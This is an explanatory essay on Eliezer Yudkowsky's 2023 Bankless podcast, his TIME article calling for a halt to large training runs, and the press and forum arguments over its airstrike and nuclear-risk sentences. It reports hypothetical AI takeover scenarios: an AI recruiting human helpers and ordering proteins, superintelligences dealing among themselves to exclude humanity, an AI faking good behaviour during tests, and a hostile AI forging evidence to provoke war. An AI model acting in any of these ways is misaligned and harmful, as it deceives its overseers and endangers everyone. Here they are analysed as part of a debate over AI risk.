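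They also sold the episode as a digital collectible, in an edition of 100 recorded on the Ethereum blockchain. Bankless (2023) wrote in the listing that, according to Yudkowsky, "we're already too late" and humanity was doomed. The artwork came from his answer to Adams about good AIs fighting bad ones. Bankless promised 10% of the proceeds to what it called his "MIRI Foundation", but it is unclear how much this raised or whether MIRI received it.

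The episode's description was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky had been. When Hoffman asked whether all hope was lost, Yudkowsky said that he would keep fighting until the end, which he wouldn't do if he had literally zero hope. He had also said he wasn't sure there was enough time left. These differences matter little to whether someone should be frightened, but they matter more to someone deciding whether to work on the problem. The listing also asked people to pay to hear that the situation was hopeless. Still, Adams, one of the hosts, seems to have been shaken, and he said he was still trying to find an answer to what he had heard.

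### The follow-up session

Yudkowsky had offered to take questions if listeners were interested, and he returned within days for a live session on Twitter. At the end Adams thanked him for joining a "collectibles call", so the session was partly an event for the sale. It was still the more searching of the two conversations, because the questioners had had time to think of objections.

One listener pointed out that an AI on the internet has no hands. Yudkowsky answered that it would use people's hands at first, since many people would be glad to help, and then build faster machinery of its own. He joked that Bing already had its partisans. Hoffman asked whether this scenario depended on better robots, and Yudkowsky replied that it depended on the AI being able to invent them.

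Another asked why an AI wouldn't just leave Earth and ignore us. Yudkowsky agreed that it would need to care about people only a tiny amount to spare them. But he thought this was as hard to arrange as making it care completely, just as somebody has to write all of Windows 11 even if a computer runs it only a tiny fraction of the time. This looks like one of his weaker analogies, because nobody gets Windows 11 by accident, whereas he had argued throughout that training fills a mind with accidental desires. Some humans also do care about cows and chickens. He put that down to details of human evolution that wouldn't simply reappear in an AI. He may be right, but then the disagreement is about what training on human writing produces, which the analogy doesn't address.

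Adams also passed on the complaint that every generation has its prophets of doom. Yudkowsky answered with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past trials and s the number of times it happened. Someone who knows only that people once said nuclear weapons would destroy the world, and that they didn't, has one trial and no successes, which gives 1/3 for AI. Adding other failed prophecies lowers the estimate as far as one likes. His point was that a person can learn only about prophets from this kind of counting, and has to study how nuclear weapons or AI work to learn about them.

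Yudkowsky was also unconvinced by the proposal to ask a very capable AI how to solve alignment, because people would first need one they could trust to answer honestly. Asked what OpenAI should do, he suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI", stop generating excitement and look for systems that are easier to align, though he expected it to fail even then.

### How many people heard it?

The YouTube page of Bankless (2023) showed 294,537 views in a copy dated 6 September 2025, a respectable number for a long interview on a specialist channel. This total can't show how many people heard Yudkowsky before the TIME article, because it covers two and a half years, during most of which he was much better known than in February 2023. It also leaves out people who listened through a podcast app.

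The only evidence of the episode's reach in its first days is the impression of the LessWrong users who posted the *Full Transcript* within a week. They explained that the podcast had "gotten a lot of traction" and that some people prefer reading. A transcript of the follow-up session appeared on the forum on 28 February. Both transcripts contained mistakes, some of them serious, and on 13 March Rob Bensinger, who had edited the 2021 chat logs, posted corrected versions. The *Full Transcript* later adopted his text. The transcripts brought the argument back to the forum in a form that people could quote, but quotations from before mid-March may contain errors.

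The comments under the transcript on LessWrong show that even readers there found it hard to follow. One commenter thought that Yudkowsky's "nerdy" tangents and idioms distanced him from researchers he might have won over, and asked for something more digestible. The same person seemed to assume that MIRI's staff put the chance of AGI within fifteen years above 90%. Another commenter, who evidently knew the staff, found that wildly overconfident and said that some of them put it at 50% by 2038. The confusion is natural, since someone who hears that AI will almost certainly kill everyone is likely to assume that this will almost certainly happen soon.

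### Robin Hanson's reply

On 17 April, eight weeks after Yudkowsky's episode, the hosts followed one of his suggestions and released an interview with Hanson, the George Mason University economist with whom he had once shared the blog Overcoming Bias. They called it a sequel. Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023) has a title as certain as that of Yudkowsky's episode, but makes the opposite claim.

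Hanson's main objection was to the idea that a single AI would get far ahead of everything else. He thought a civil war among many AIs was more likely than domination by one. If several systems have similar abilities, any that tries to seize control has to overcome the others, which makes the quiet takeover in Yudkowsky's story much harder. Hanson was also more worried about governments regulating AI than about AI itself. That concern was more urgent in April, after the pause letter and the TIME article, than it would have been in February.

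Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about this on and off since the late 2000s. Yudkowsky told Adams that events had since turned out "well to the Yudkowsky side" of his own position in that debate, and acknowledged that Hanson disagreed. When asked in February about good AIs fighting bad ones, Yudkowsky said there wouldn't be any good ones, because the first very powerful AI would kill everyone before anybody had learned to make a good one. That doesn't fully answer Hanson's objection, because rival AIs needn't be good to get in each other's way. *AGI Ruin* gives a better answer, arguing that twenty superintelligences with different goals would make a deal with each other and leave humanity out of it.

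Yudkowsky and Hanson mainly disagree about how large a lead one AI system could gain, and whether people would have anything to bargain with if no system pulled ahead. Yudkowsky's evidence for a large lead was again Go, where DeepMind's programs went from matching professionals to beating everyone within a couple of years. Hanson can reply that Go programs didn't have to compete with an economy full of other programs. The interview didn't settle the disagreement, and neither did the chatbots of 2023.

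### Did Bankless lead to TIME?

TIME published Yudkowsky's article on 29 March, 37 days after the podcast. The best evidence of a connection is a profile from later that year. TIME (2023) reported that he had decided to spend his time telling people not to build such systems, and that he began by appearing on Bankless. He told the magazine that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", and that when people listened he "doubled down".

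This agrees with what he said at the time. He called the interview an experiment and thought that probably no good would come of it. The reception plausibly made him more eager to speak to a general audience again. But the profile makes him sound as if he had more of a plan than he did. He told Adams that he had time for podcasts because he was on sabbatical, burned out after twenty years, and that he hadn't come on the show out of any concrete hope. The profile also treats "Death With Dignity" as a real change to MIRI's mission, though MIRI's staff had denied that it was, so I would trust its quotations more than its account of events.

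In the newsletter it resumed in 2024, MIRI wrote that the TIME article "kicked off" its new wave of public outreach, and the passage doesn't mention Bankless. MIRI's media page lists the podcast under February and the article under March, without connecting them.

None of these accounts explains who proposed the article or whether anyone at TIME had heard the podcast, so it is unknown whether the podcast led to the commission. The pause letter of 22 March is a more likely immediate cause, since the article was a response to it. The evidence does indicate that the podcast came first and that its reception encouraged Yudkowsky to go on.

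## What did the TIME article of March 2023 say, and how did it come about?

Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) appeared on TIME's website on 29 March. He was replying to the pause letter, which the Future of Life Institute had published that day, though it is dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier.

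More than 1,100 people had signed the open letter by the time Slashdot, a technology news site, linked to Yudkowsky's article the same day. Business Insider put the number at 1,125. *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, highlighted several signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It also listed Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who both ran AI companies. According to a LessWrong commenter, many people on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suspected that companies that were behind in AI were trying to make the leaders wait.

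Yudkowsky thought the six-month pause the letter called for would be better than nothing, and he said he respected the people who had signed. He did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. It warned about "human-competitive" AI, but he was worried about AI that is smarter than people, and he thought a laboratory might pass that point without noticing. He would have supported six months if anyone had a plan for survival that needed only six months, but he knew of none.

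### The argument and the demands

Yudkowsky's main claim in TIME was that if anyone builds a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die." He called this the obvious thing to expect, not a remote chance, but gave no percentage. He said many researchers who had studied the subject, himself included, expected this outcome, but he didn't say how many or what share of the field they were. He also said that people could in principle survive building something much smarter than themselves, given preparation, new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI.

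His reason was that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, or about conscious life in general. An AI that doesn't care would use people's atoms for something else, as he had told the Bankless hosts. He compared a fight against it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, or the 11th century going to war with the 21st. He asked readers to picture an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people and starts out confined to computers. He wrote that it would not stay there long, and repeated his example of mail-order proteins.

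He then wrote that OpenAI planned to have some future AI do its "alignment homework", and that hearing this should make any sensible person panic. He didn't explain why in the article, but in the Bankless follow-up session he had said that people would first need an AI they could trust to answer honestly. He wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. Readers could easily have taken this to mean that nobody there was working on the problem, but members of DeepMind's alignment team had published their opinions of his list of arguments seven months earlier. He also quoted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who had said in February that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Yudkowsky thought no chief executive would talk like this in a sane world.

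Between the two criticisms, he digressed on consciousness. He wrote that the danger doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious, since it comes from any system powerful enough at finding ways to reach an outcome. But he added that nobody can tell whether an AI is aware of itself, and that companies might one day own beings that ought to have rights. He thought GPT-4 was probably only imitating what people write about self-awareness. If GPT-5 were as big an advance over GPT-4 as GPT-4 was over GPT-3, he thought, people could no longer justifiably say that it was probably not self-aware.

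More than sixty years had passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023. In the article's only estimate of time, Yudkowsky wrote that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. By "safe" he meant only that it wouldn't kill everybody. He thought people would also have to succeed on the first try, as he had argued in 2022. He wrote that if AGI research had to meet even the standards for a bridge that carries a couple of thousand cars, the authorities would close the whole field the next day.

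The personal passage comes just before the demands. On 16 March Yudkowsky's partner e-mailed him that she had seen how well GPT-4 did on standardised tests on the same day her daughter lost a tooth, and that everything was going too fast. Yudkowsky quoted the e-mail with her permission. He wrote that when insiders talk about their grief at a child's first lost tooth, because they think she won't get to grow up, it is too late for political manoeuvring over a six-month pause. He never says in the article that the girl is his own child.

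He asked for the following:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries
- the closure of all large GPU clusters
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which would come down over the years
- immediate agreements between countries, so that the work doesn't simply move abroad
- a record of every GPU sold

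The ceiling on computing power has to come down over time because better training methods let a developer build a more capable model each year with the same computing power. Yudkowsky also wanted the United States, if it went first, to show China that it wasn't seeking an advantage. The airstrike sentence follows the demand to track GPUs and is about countries outside the agreement. Readers began arguing about the airstrike sentence within hours.

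Yudkowsky might allow one exception, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, without internet text and not to the point where they can talk or plan. He would drop it at once if it complicated matters. He gave no reason for it in the article, and a LessWrong reader asked why an AI trained on biology would be any less dangerous. He explained the exception to an interviewer the next day. He didn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, and hoped that biology might offer a way to make people smarter, which he thought was more likely to go well than making a very smart AI.

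The demands leave out much that a law would need. Yudkowsky doesn't say what counts as a "large" training run, where the ceiling should start, who would keep track of the GPUs or what would have to happen before the moratorium could end. An opinion article has little room for such details, and he was trying to show how much would be necessary. He also didn't believe governments would meet the demands. On 31 March he wrote on Twitter that he expected everyone to die, and that he had spent twenty years trying to make sure there were other options.

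### Who asked for it, and who wrote the headline?

The only evidence of how TIME commissioned the article is second-hand. In the LessWrong thread about it, also titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one user dismissed it as a contribution to "TIME Ideas", the magazine's opinion section, with less vetting than a popular newsletter. Another replied that a TIME staff writer had told them the magazine approached Yudkowsky to write something. That seems credible, but it doesn't show whether TIME asked before or after it knew about the pause letter.

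He probably knew about the letter beforehand. He published a finished reply on the day it became public, and his phrase "I refrained from signing" suggests he had been given the chance to sign. If he saw the letter around 22 March, he had about a week to write. Neither he nor TIME seems to have confirmed that he saw it early.

Users in the same thread pointed out that TIME had promoted Yudkowsky's article as well as publishing it. The magazine had commissioned an illustration from Lon Tweeten, an animation of yellow circuits forming a mushroom cloud on a red background, and made the article one of four "Editor's picks", the only opinion piece among them. The animation appeared at the top of the article, whose readers would soon be arguing about nuclear war.

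No public account of the editing exists either. One LessWrong user was surprised that TIME had let Yudkowsky write in his own style, which suggests light editing. One sentence differs between two copies of the article, though its meaning is the same. On the evening the article appeared, the user jacquesthibs (2023) quoted it on the Effective Altruism Forum with the words "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries." In the full text that someone posted there later, with Yudkowsky's notes of 30 and 31 March, the sentence reads "No exceptions for governments and militaries." Either TIME shortened the sentence after publication or the later copy came from a slightly different version.

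TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists the article as "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough". This is probably a second, shorter headline, which magazines often keep for lists and search engines. It seems not to have been the original, because Slashdot and jacquesthibs both used the "Shut it All Down" headline on 29 March, though it may have been at the top of the article for a few minutes. Nobody has said who wrote either headline. The "Shut it All Down" one is more alarming but faithful to the article, which Yudkowsky ends by telling readers twice to shut it down.

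### What became of the argument in *AGI Ruin*

The article appeared nine months after Yudkowsky posted his list of lethalities on LessWrong in June 2022. It repeats most of the list's conclusions but leaves out much of the reasoning.

| Point | *AGI Ruin*, June 2022 | TIME, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Everybody dies, if people build AGI by present methods | The same, and all other life on Earth with them |
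| Only one try | Central, with reasons why practice on weaker systems may mislead | Central, with a comparison to bridges |
| How an AI might act | Mail-order proteins, microscopic factories, everyone dead in the same second | Mail-order proteins, in one sentence |
| Why it wouldn't care about people | Human evolution, flawed scores, raters who make mistakes | Nobody knows how to make it care |
| Good behaviour during tests | A clever AI may fake it | Not mentioned |
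| What goes on inside a model | Researchers can't read its plans | "Giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers |
| Rival developers | Somebody must use an aligned AI to stop them | Governments must stop them |
| A worldwide halt | Too difficult to count on | The proposal |

The arguments about training were the most technical part of the 2022 list, and they connected "nobody knows how to make an AI care" with "so it will kill us". Without them, a TIME reader learns that an AI might want the wrong things but little about why its makers couldn't test it and fix it. Yudkowsky had already left most of these arguments out on Bankless. They would have been hard to fit into a magazine article, but omitting them weakened the case, and some of the first readers noticed.

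The last two rows of the table are related. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought somebody would have to carry out a "pivotal act" with an aligned AI, such as burning all GPUs. In the TIME article he wanted governments to close the GPU clusters by law, which would have much the same effect without the AI. He had already told the Bankless hosts in February that he would close them if he had "God mode", but now he presented the idea as a policy.

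The falling ceiling partly answers his 2022 objection that if hardware and software kept improving, a joint halt would only buy time. It makes up for better software without banning its development, so it would work only as long as governments lowered the ceiling at least as fast as researchers improved their methods.

He explained in the article why he had changed his approach. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about extinction risk, they tended to respond that maybe nobody should build AGI, and this gave him a "tiny flash of hope". He told the interviewer on 30 March that he had always assumed the idea had no popular support, and that it seemed foolish and undignified not to say what ought to be done. When asked why he didn't wait for a more frightening model, he replied that he couldn't predict what GPT-5 would be able to do, and that by then companies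 might have built GPT-4's successors into everything, which would make a halt harder.

His forecast was therefore about the same as in June 2022, but he had changed his mind about what the public would listen to because of what a few friends had reported.

### The first days on the forums

jacquesthibs, who posted the article to the Effective Altruism Forum, was deeply worried by it. He didn't think the proposal would work, and expected that people concerned about alignment would lose credibility with those who were sympathetic but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. He also thought Yudkowsky too cynical about the main laboratories. The post nevertheless received 212 points, and one strand of the discussion below it was about whether the article would put ordinary readers off.

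A user called lilly sent the article to four friends who didn't work on AI, weren't effective altruists and didn't live near San Francisco, and reported their reactions in a comment that received 124 points. All four wanted more caution or more safeguards. One compared disagreeing with Yudkowsky to an anti-vaxxer arguing with a virologist. Two found the article overwrought or a little over the top because steps in the argument were missing. One of these two didn't see why an AI would want our atoms, given how little anyone knows about what it would want. The arguments about training used to supply that step.

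Four friends of one forum user are a tiny sample, and lilly said they weren't typical TIME readers, but nobody else in the thread had as much evidence. When Wil Perkins objected that showing the article to outsiders could turn them against effective altruism, she answered that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million and that the article never mentions effective altruism.

The most heated exchange was about Yudkowsky's description of people who build AI. He had written that many of them think they are heading for catastrophe and keep going because others would continue without them. TeddyW, who identified himself as an AI developer, replied that he and his colleagues didn't believe the prediction. He said they expected AI to do great good and were "not the monsters" the article made them out to be. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the 2021 chat logs, believed TeddyW was speaking honestly for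 himself and many others, but said he also knew of plenty of people in the field who thought AGI was likely to kill everyone and worked on it anyway.

Another user, Linch, wrote that researchers who publish at the leading conferences often put the chance of extinction or something comparable at a few per cent in surveys, though he said it was hard to have much confidence in the figures. People he had talked to at OpenAI and DeepMind tended to say between 0.1% and 10%, and he didn't think he had met anyone working on AGI who put it above 50%. If that is typical, Yudkowsky's sentence was misleading, because readers would assume that these researchers thought catastrophe likely. Linch didn't think the difference mattered much morally, since someone who accepts a 5% chance of killing everybody also has a lot to explain.

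LessWrong users were generally more enthusiastic. One called the article Yudkowsky's writing at its best and said a very non-technical friend had just sent her the link. Another still planned to sign the pause letter, but liked that Yudkowsky had spelled out how large a request was needed. A third thought the article was honest where the letter was political, and claimed that until that week no world leader had known the debate existed. Somebody replied with counterexamples: Barack Obama had discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with WIRED in 2016, and his administration had cited MIRI's papers in a report on AI the same year.

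The criticisms there were more specific than the praise. One user wrote that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify saying "everyone will die" without expressing uncertainty. The user also called the passage about the tooth misleading because it presented the feelings of one insider's partner as "the insider conversation", when that insider was at the extreme end of the field. A defender answered that most people building AGI took the danger seriously, putting it at perhaps 5% or more, and that he had felt the same way about his own daughter for about two years. He eventually agreed that a few disclaimers would have helped.

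Others disputed particular arguments. One commenter pointed out that researchers had published partial explanations of how neural networks work, so it was untrue that nobody had any idea what goes on inside them. Another thought the comparisons with chess and the 11th century were misleading, because humanity already controls the world and its factories, an enormous advantage that the AI would have to overcome. Yudkowsky's answer on Bankless, that an AI would start by using people's hands, isn't in the article. A commenter who estimated the risk at about 1% objected that a long halt might delay medical advances that could save hundreds of millions of lives. Several users replied that even a 1% chance of losing everyone was enough to justify a long delay.

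Some users who agreed with the article wished somebody else had written it. One, who worked on AI risk, called Yudkowsky obnoxious, arrogant and, most importantly, disliked, and feared the public would associate the whole subject with him. "Who else is gonna write the article?" another asked. On the Effective Altruism Forum, ThomasW thought this worry was out of date, because so many well-known people, including Musk and Harari, were now talking about AI risk that one man's reputation could no longer discredit the rest.

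jacquesthibs was less certain of his own objections by 31 March. The article had "blown up way more than I expected", he wrote, and he was beginning to see how it might bring more money into alignment research. As an example he mentioned that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had just started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

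## Did he call for airstrikes and nuclear war?

Yudkowsky asked governments to be willing to bomb a datacentre in one situation, when a country outside an international ban on large training runs was building it. He did not ask anyone to use nuclear weapons, but he wrote that governments should care more about preventing extinction by AI than about preventing a nuclear war, and should accept some risk of such a war to stop large training runs. Most outlets shortened this, usually dropping the conditions first. But VICE's headline, that he thought nuclear war was preferable to advanced AI, was closer to what he wrote than his later explanations suggest.

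### The two sentences

The airstrike sentence comes last in Yudkowsky's list of demands in TIME, after closing GPU clusters and tracking chips. If intelligence shows that "a country outside the agreement" is building a GPU cluster, he wrote, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

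He wrote this as an instruction without saying who should do the bombing. The surrounding paragraph is about agreements between countries, which points to the governments that have signed. He doesn't say whether all of them would have to approve an attack. The target would be a datacentre in a country that hasn't signed. The agreement has to exist first, and in March 2023 it didn't, so he wasn't telling anyone to bomb a datacentre at that time.

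The word "rogue" is a little confusing here because it suggests breaking a rule, and a country that never signed the ban wouldn't have broken one. Yudkowsky writes as though the ban would apply to every country once enough powerful ones had agreed on it, and critics soon asked what authority would justify that.

The sentence about nuclear war is in the next paragraph. He wrote that countries should tell one another openly that they treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

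Yudkowsky doesn't say who would use nuclear weapons first. People who talk of running a risk usually mean an outcome they hope to avoid, so the natural reading is that the allies would bomb a datacentre with conventional weapons and its owner might respond with nuclear ones. Because he doesn't spell this out, a hurried reader who sees "airstrike" and "nuclear exchange" in neighbouring paragraphs may connect them differently.

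### What the outlets printed

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quoted both passages almost in full, so anyone who read past the opening paragraphs could check the headline against them. Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence but left out the nuclear one. Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*, preserves Futurism's headline, which ended with "to Stop Rise of AI". The table compares the two outlets' wording with Yudkowsky's.

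| Claim | Outlet | Does the TIME text support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war is preferable to developing advanced AI | VICE (headline) | In part. He ranked extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war, but thought people could in principle survive advanced AI after enough preparation |
| The world should threaten to nuke countries that won't stop AI research | VICE | No. The only attack he proposed was an airstrike on a datacentre |
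| The actions he wants would "inevitably" cause a wider war | VICE | No. He wrote of "some risk" |
| Great powers should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange | VICE | In part. He ranked the two dangers in this order, but asked governments to accept a risk of nuclear war, not to start one |
| There should be a ceiling on the "power draw" of computers that train AI | VICE | No. He wanted a ceiling on computing power, not electricity |
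| An expert calls for bombing data centres to stop the rise of AI | Futurism (headline) | In part. He meant datacentres in countries outside an agreement that nobody had yet made |
| The solution is to shut AI down "by any means necessary" | Futurism | No. He listed particular measures, all of them for governments to take |

VICE's headline is the hardest to judge. Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI, if built with anything like present methods, to kill everyone. He considered that worse than a nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. Anyone who accepts both claims prefers nuclear war to building such an AI now. VICE left the first claim out of its headline, so someone who read only the headline would think he preferred nuclear war to improvements in software.

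The claim about threatening to nuke countries is wrong, and it is the one he objected to most. Under Yudkowsky's plan, the allies would accept a risk of nuclear war, but no government would aim a nuclear weapon at a datacentre. VICE misreported this as a threat to use nuclear weapons. The mistake is somewhat understandable, because a coalition that announces it will bomb a nuclear power's datacentre, whatever that country threatens in return, is practising a kind of brinkmanship, and the announcement works partly because everyone fears it could lead to nuclear war.

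VICE also misunderstood which countries would be fighting. It assumed the United States and China were the most likely to bomb each other's data centres, and pointed out that either would respond with war. It found it hard to imagine the Pentagon, which had just shot down a Chinese balloon, tolerating an airstrike on a data centre in San Antonio. But in Yudkowsky's article both countries are supposed to be inside the agreement, and he wanted the United States to show China that it wasn't seeking an advantage. If the two never agree, there is no moratorium to enforce. VICE thought it was "asinine" to believe one nuclear superpower could persuade another to stop working on AI. It may be right, but that is an objection to the treaty rather than the airstrike.

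VICE also objected that nuclear weapons exist and people have seen what they do, whereas the AI that Yudkowsky fears may never arrive. It called existing systems "stochastic parrots", a phrase it credited to the researcher Timnit Gebru, meaning programs with no mind of their own. Much of the article starts from this view, which would make it monstrous to risk any nuclear war to stop AI. VICE was more worried about scams and about facial recognition that had put innocent Black people in jail. It also brought up Roko's basilisk as Yudkowsky's previous claim to fame. The article seldom separates what Yudkowsky proposed from what VICE thought would follow.

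Futurism's article was friendlier than its headline. It fairly summarised his reasons for not signing the pause letter and, though it teased him for "but what about the children" posturing, concluded that someone who had studied the danger for so long might be worth hearing. It called the girl who lost a tooth the couple's daughter, though he hadn't written that.

The trade press was more accurate. Data Center Dynamics, whose readers run data centres, put almost the exact words of the airstrike sentence in its headline and reported that he thought we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centres. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* opened with the claim that "we may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity", which leaves out the international agreement but keeps "may" and "rogue". Mike Solana, who runs the newsletter Pirate Wires, dropped both words in *Bomb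 the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* and described the suggestion as one that "we start bombing data centers", although Yudkowsky had not proposed starting to bomb them.

### What Yudkowsky said he meant

Yudkowsky replied on Twitter on 30 March, mainly to people who said he had called for violence. He wrote that George Orwell and the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit that politics rests on force. Orwell thought totalitarian governments described killings in vague language so that the public would support brutal policies without seeing the harm they did. Heinlein thought unarmed citizens should not feel superior to the police and soldiers who carry guns to protect them.

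On this view, anyone who proposes a law is proposing that people who defy it go to jail, and that the authorities shoot those who try to escape. Anyone who proposes an effective treaty may be proposing sanctions that starve families, or a war. Yudkowsky said he had stated what enforcing the treaty could involve so that honest opponents could argue that it wasn't worth it. He thought it unfair that people were punishing him for this, and singled out self-described libertarians.

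He then distinguished lawful force from unlawful force. He argued that people who say they don't endorse violence don't normally mean that nobody should pay taxes or hit a mugger. He didn't claim that lawful force is always right, and allowed that there is a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. But he thought that a person who shoots a city councillor over bad housing rules, and justifies it by calling the councillor violent, is misusing the word. He added that calling his proposal violence might encourage terrorism.

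Yudkowsky had distinguished individual violence from state enforcement nearly seven weeks before the article appeared. On 10 February, he complained on Twitter of a campaign to pretend that alignment researchers advocated violence. Asked to clarify, he explained that by violence he meant individuals initiating force. He said he would support police or even military action to close laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens, and would wholeheartedly back an international treaty against large training runs.

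In his second answer, on 31 March, he said the coalition should destroy the datacentre even if its owner was a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. The risk he had written about was therefore that the other side would use nuclear weapons, and he saw no reason to give up the taboo against using them first. He had wanted to be explicit because he thought both world wars began when countries failed to make clear what they would fight over. If Britain, America and China believed that a Russian GPU cluster might kill everyone, he argued, they would attack it whatever Russia threatened, even if they were mistaken about the danger, so it was better for Russia to know this in advance.

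He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories, and that an alliance promising to strike a non-member would be extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He thought that without the strike, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. He did not expect any government to adopt the policy. He called it a horrible last resort, and described it only as something a coalition of nuclear countries could choose to do if many people woke up one day and decided they didn't want to die.

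These answers refute the claim that he wanted to nuke anyone, but they deal less well with how he ranked the dangers of AI and nuclear war. When he explained the nuclear sentence on 31 March, he quoted it with an ellipsis in place of the words that put preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He defended "some risk" but not this stronger claim. He probably still believed it, since it follows from what he expects AI to do, but he didn't answer critics who found it shocking.

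On the Bankless podcast in February, Yudkowsky had imagined a treaty whose members would launch a nuclear first strike on Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster. Someone who had heard the podcast therefore had some reason to read the TIME article as VICE did. When people reminded Yudkowsky of the remark, he said he had forgotten it. He explained that he had been improvising a picture of a world that had survived, at a time when he had no hope for any such policy, and wrote that he would "recant and apologize for that phrasing and example".

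### The case against the policy

Some people who had read him correctly still objected. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum knew of no treaty that lets its members use force against an outsider, except when the outsider attacks first. The reader argued that Israel's strike on Osirak was a poor precedent because Israel acted alone, under no treaty and in breach of international law. The reader added that governments had feared nuclear weapons would spread much further than they did, and had sometimes used force to prevent it, but had never signed an agreement to bomb anyone they thought was building a reactor. The reader agreed with Israel's decision but thought Yudkowsky's proposal would set a bad precedent.

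This objection also weakens the distinction between lawful and unlawful force. Police enforce laws on people who are subject to them, but a country that has refused to sign the treaty isn't subject to it, so attacking that country looks more like war than policing. Wars can be justified, but Yudkowsky's comparison with taxes and jail doesn't justify this one.

Another post on the same forum argued that the policy would increase the total danger. Its author inferred from the text alone that Yudkowsky must mean threatening to bomb datacentres in nuclear-armed countries, and asked readers to imagine China making a similar threat. In this scenario, Xi Jinping announces that AI could end the world and that China will bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States closes OpenAI within six months. The author put the chance of American compliance below 1%, because China might be bluffing and a government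 that gives in once can expect a second ultimatum. The United States would more likely speed up its AI research, take less care over safety and hide its datacentres. After six months, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller in either case.

A coalition would be more convincing than one country, but the author thought that a nuclear power outside it would behave as the United States does in the example. If most governments were worried enough to risk nuclear war, they would have better options, such as spending billions or even trillions on alignment research, imposing sanctions, or cutting off the offender's supply of chips and its internet access. The author also objected on moral grounds that the policy would let powerful countries bomb Uganda for building an AI to cure a local disease. Finally, a hostile AI could exploit the policy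 by faking evidence of a secret cluster in a nuclear-armed country, much as false reports of Iraqi weapons preceded the 2003 invasion.

The author allowed that the policy might make sense for someone who thinks extinction almost certain. As a rough calculation, suppose a full nuclear exchange would kill half of humanity. Let Δ be the amount by which the policy lowers the chance of extinction, and q the amount by which it raises the chance of nuclear war. Counting only people now alive, the policy is worth having if Δ > q/2. For someone who puts extinction at 98%, Δ could be large. Someone who puts it at 5% can gain at most five percentage points, and should reject any policy that adds more than ten points to the chance of nuclear war. The author's main argument is that Δ would be close to zero whatever the initial chance of extinction, because the threats wouldn't work.

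I think the comparison with Xi's ultimatum is a little unfair. In that example, China asks the United States to give up something China would keep. Yudkowsky's coalition would have given up large training runs itself, with no exception for its own armies, so a country that complied would not be giving its rivals an advantage. That would make compliance easier, though nobody knows by how much, and Russia would still be taking orders under threat of force.

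One commenter replied to the post that Yudkowsky was only describing how to enforce a treaty, since force backs up treaties. Another answered that most treaties depend on economic sanctions, or on each side's fear that the other will stop keeping its promises.

### Readers on his own side

Yudkowsky wrote on 31 March that his meaning would be clear to any reader who hadn't been lied to about it. The LessWrong user who posted his explanations there disagreed, saying that some forum members, though used to his writing, seemed to have got the wrong impression by themselves, probably by reading quickly. Another user concluded that he hadn't advocated violence but was "dancing fairly close to the line", and feared that people at one of the big AI companies now thought him a lunatic.

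A blogger who shares most of Yudkowsky's worries, with less certainty, defended the article at length. He thought that anyone who accused Yudkowsky of wanting nuclear strikes had misread him, exaggerated or lied. But he would have left out the two widely quoted sentences and asked for the same international ban without them. He was more critical of Yudkowsky's later answers on Twitter, where people asked him what he would do in extreme hypothetical situations. The blogger thought at least two of these answers were both wrong and unwise, and he chose not to repeat the worst ones. He also thought the boldness might have been what got the article noticed, even at a White House briefing, but said it was hard to tell which of the bold statements had helped.

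A German reader on LessWrong objected to the idea that lawful force isn't violence, arguing that by that standard the American bombing of Vietnam was non-violent. After living in countries such as Iran and South Africa, the reader did not find legality reassuring. The reader also sympathised with Yudkowsky for speaking bluntly, because only the most conscientious developers will keep to a treaty that nobody enforces.

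I agree with the blogger about the nuclear sentence, which hurt Yudkowsky a lot and added little. Readers already knew from the airstrike sentence that he thought the ban was worth fighting over. I am less sure he should have cut the airstrike sentence too, since opponents would then have asked what happens when a country refuses.

### A similar proposal in 2025

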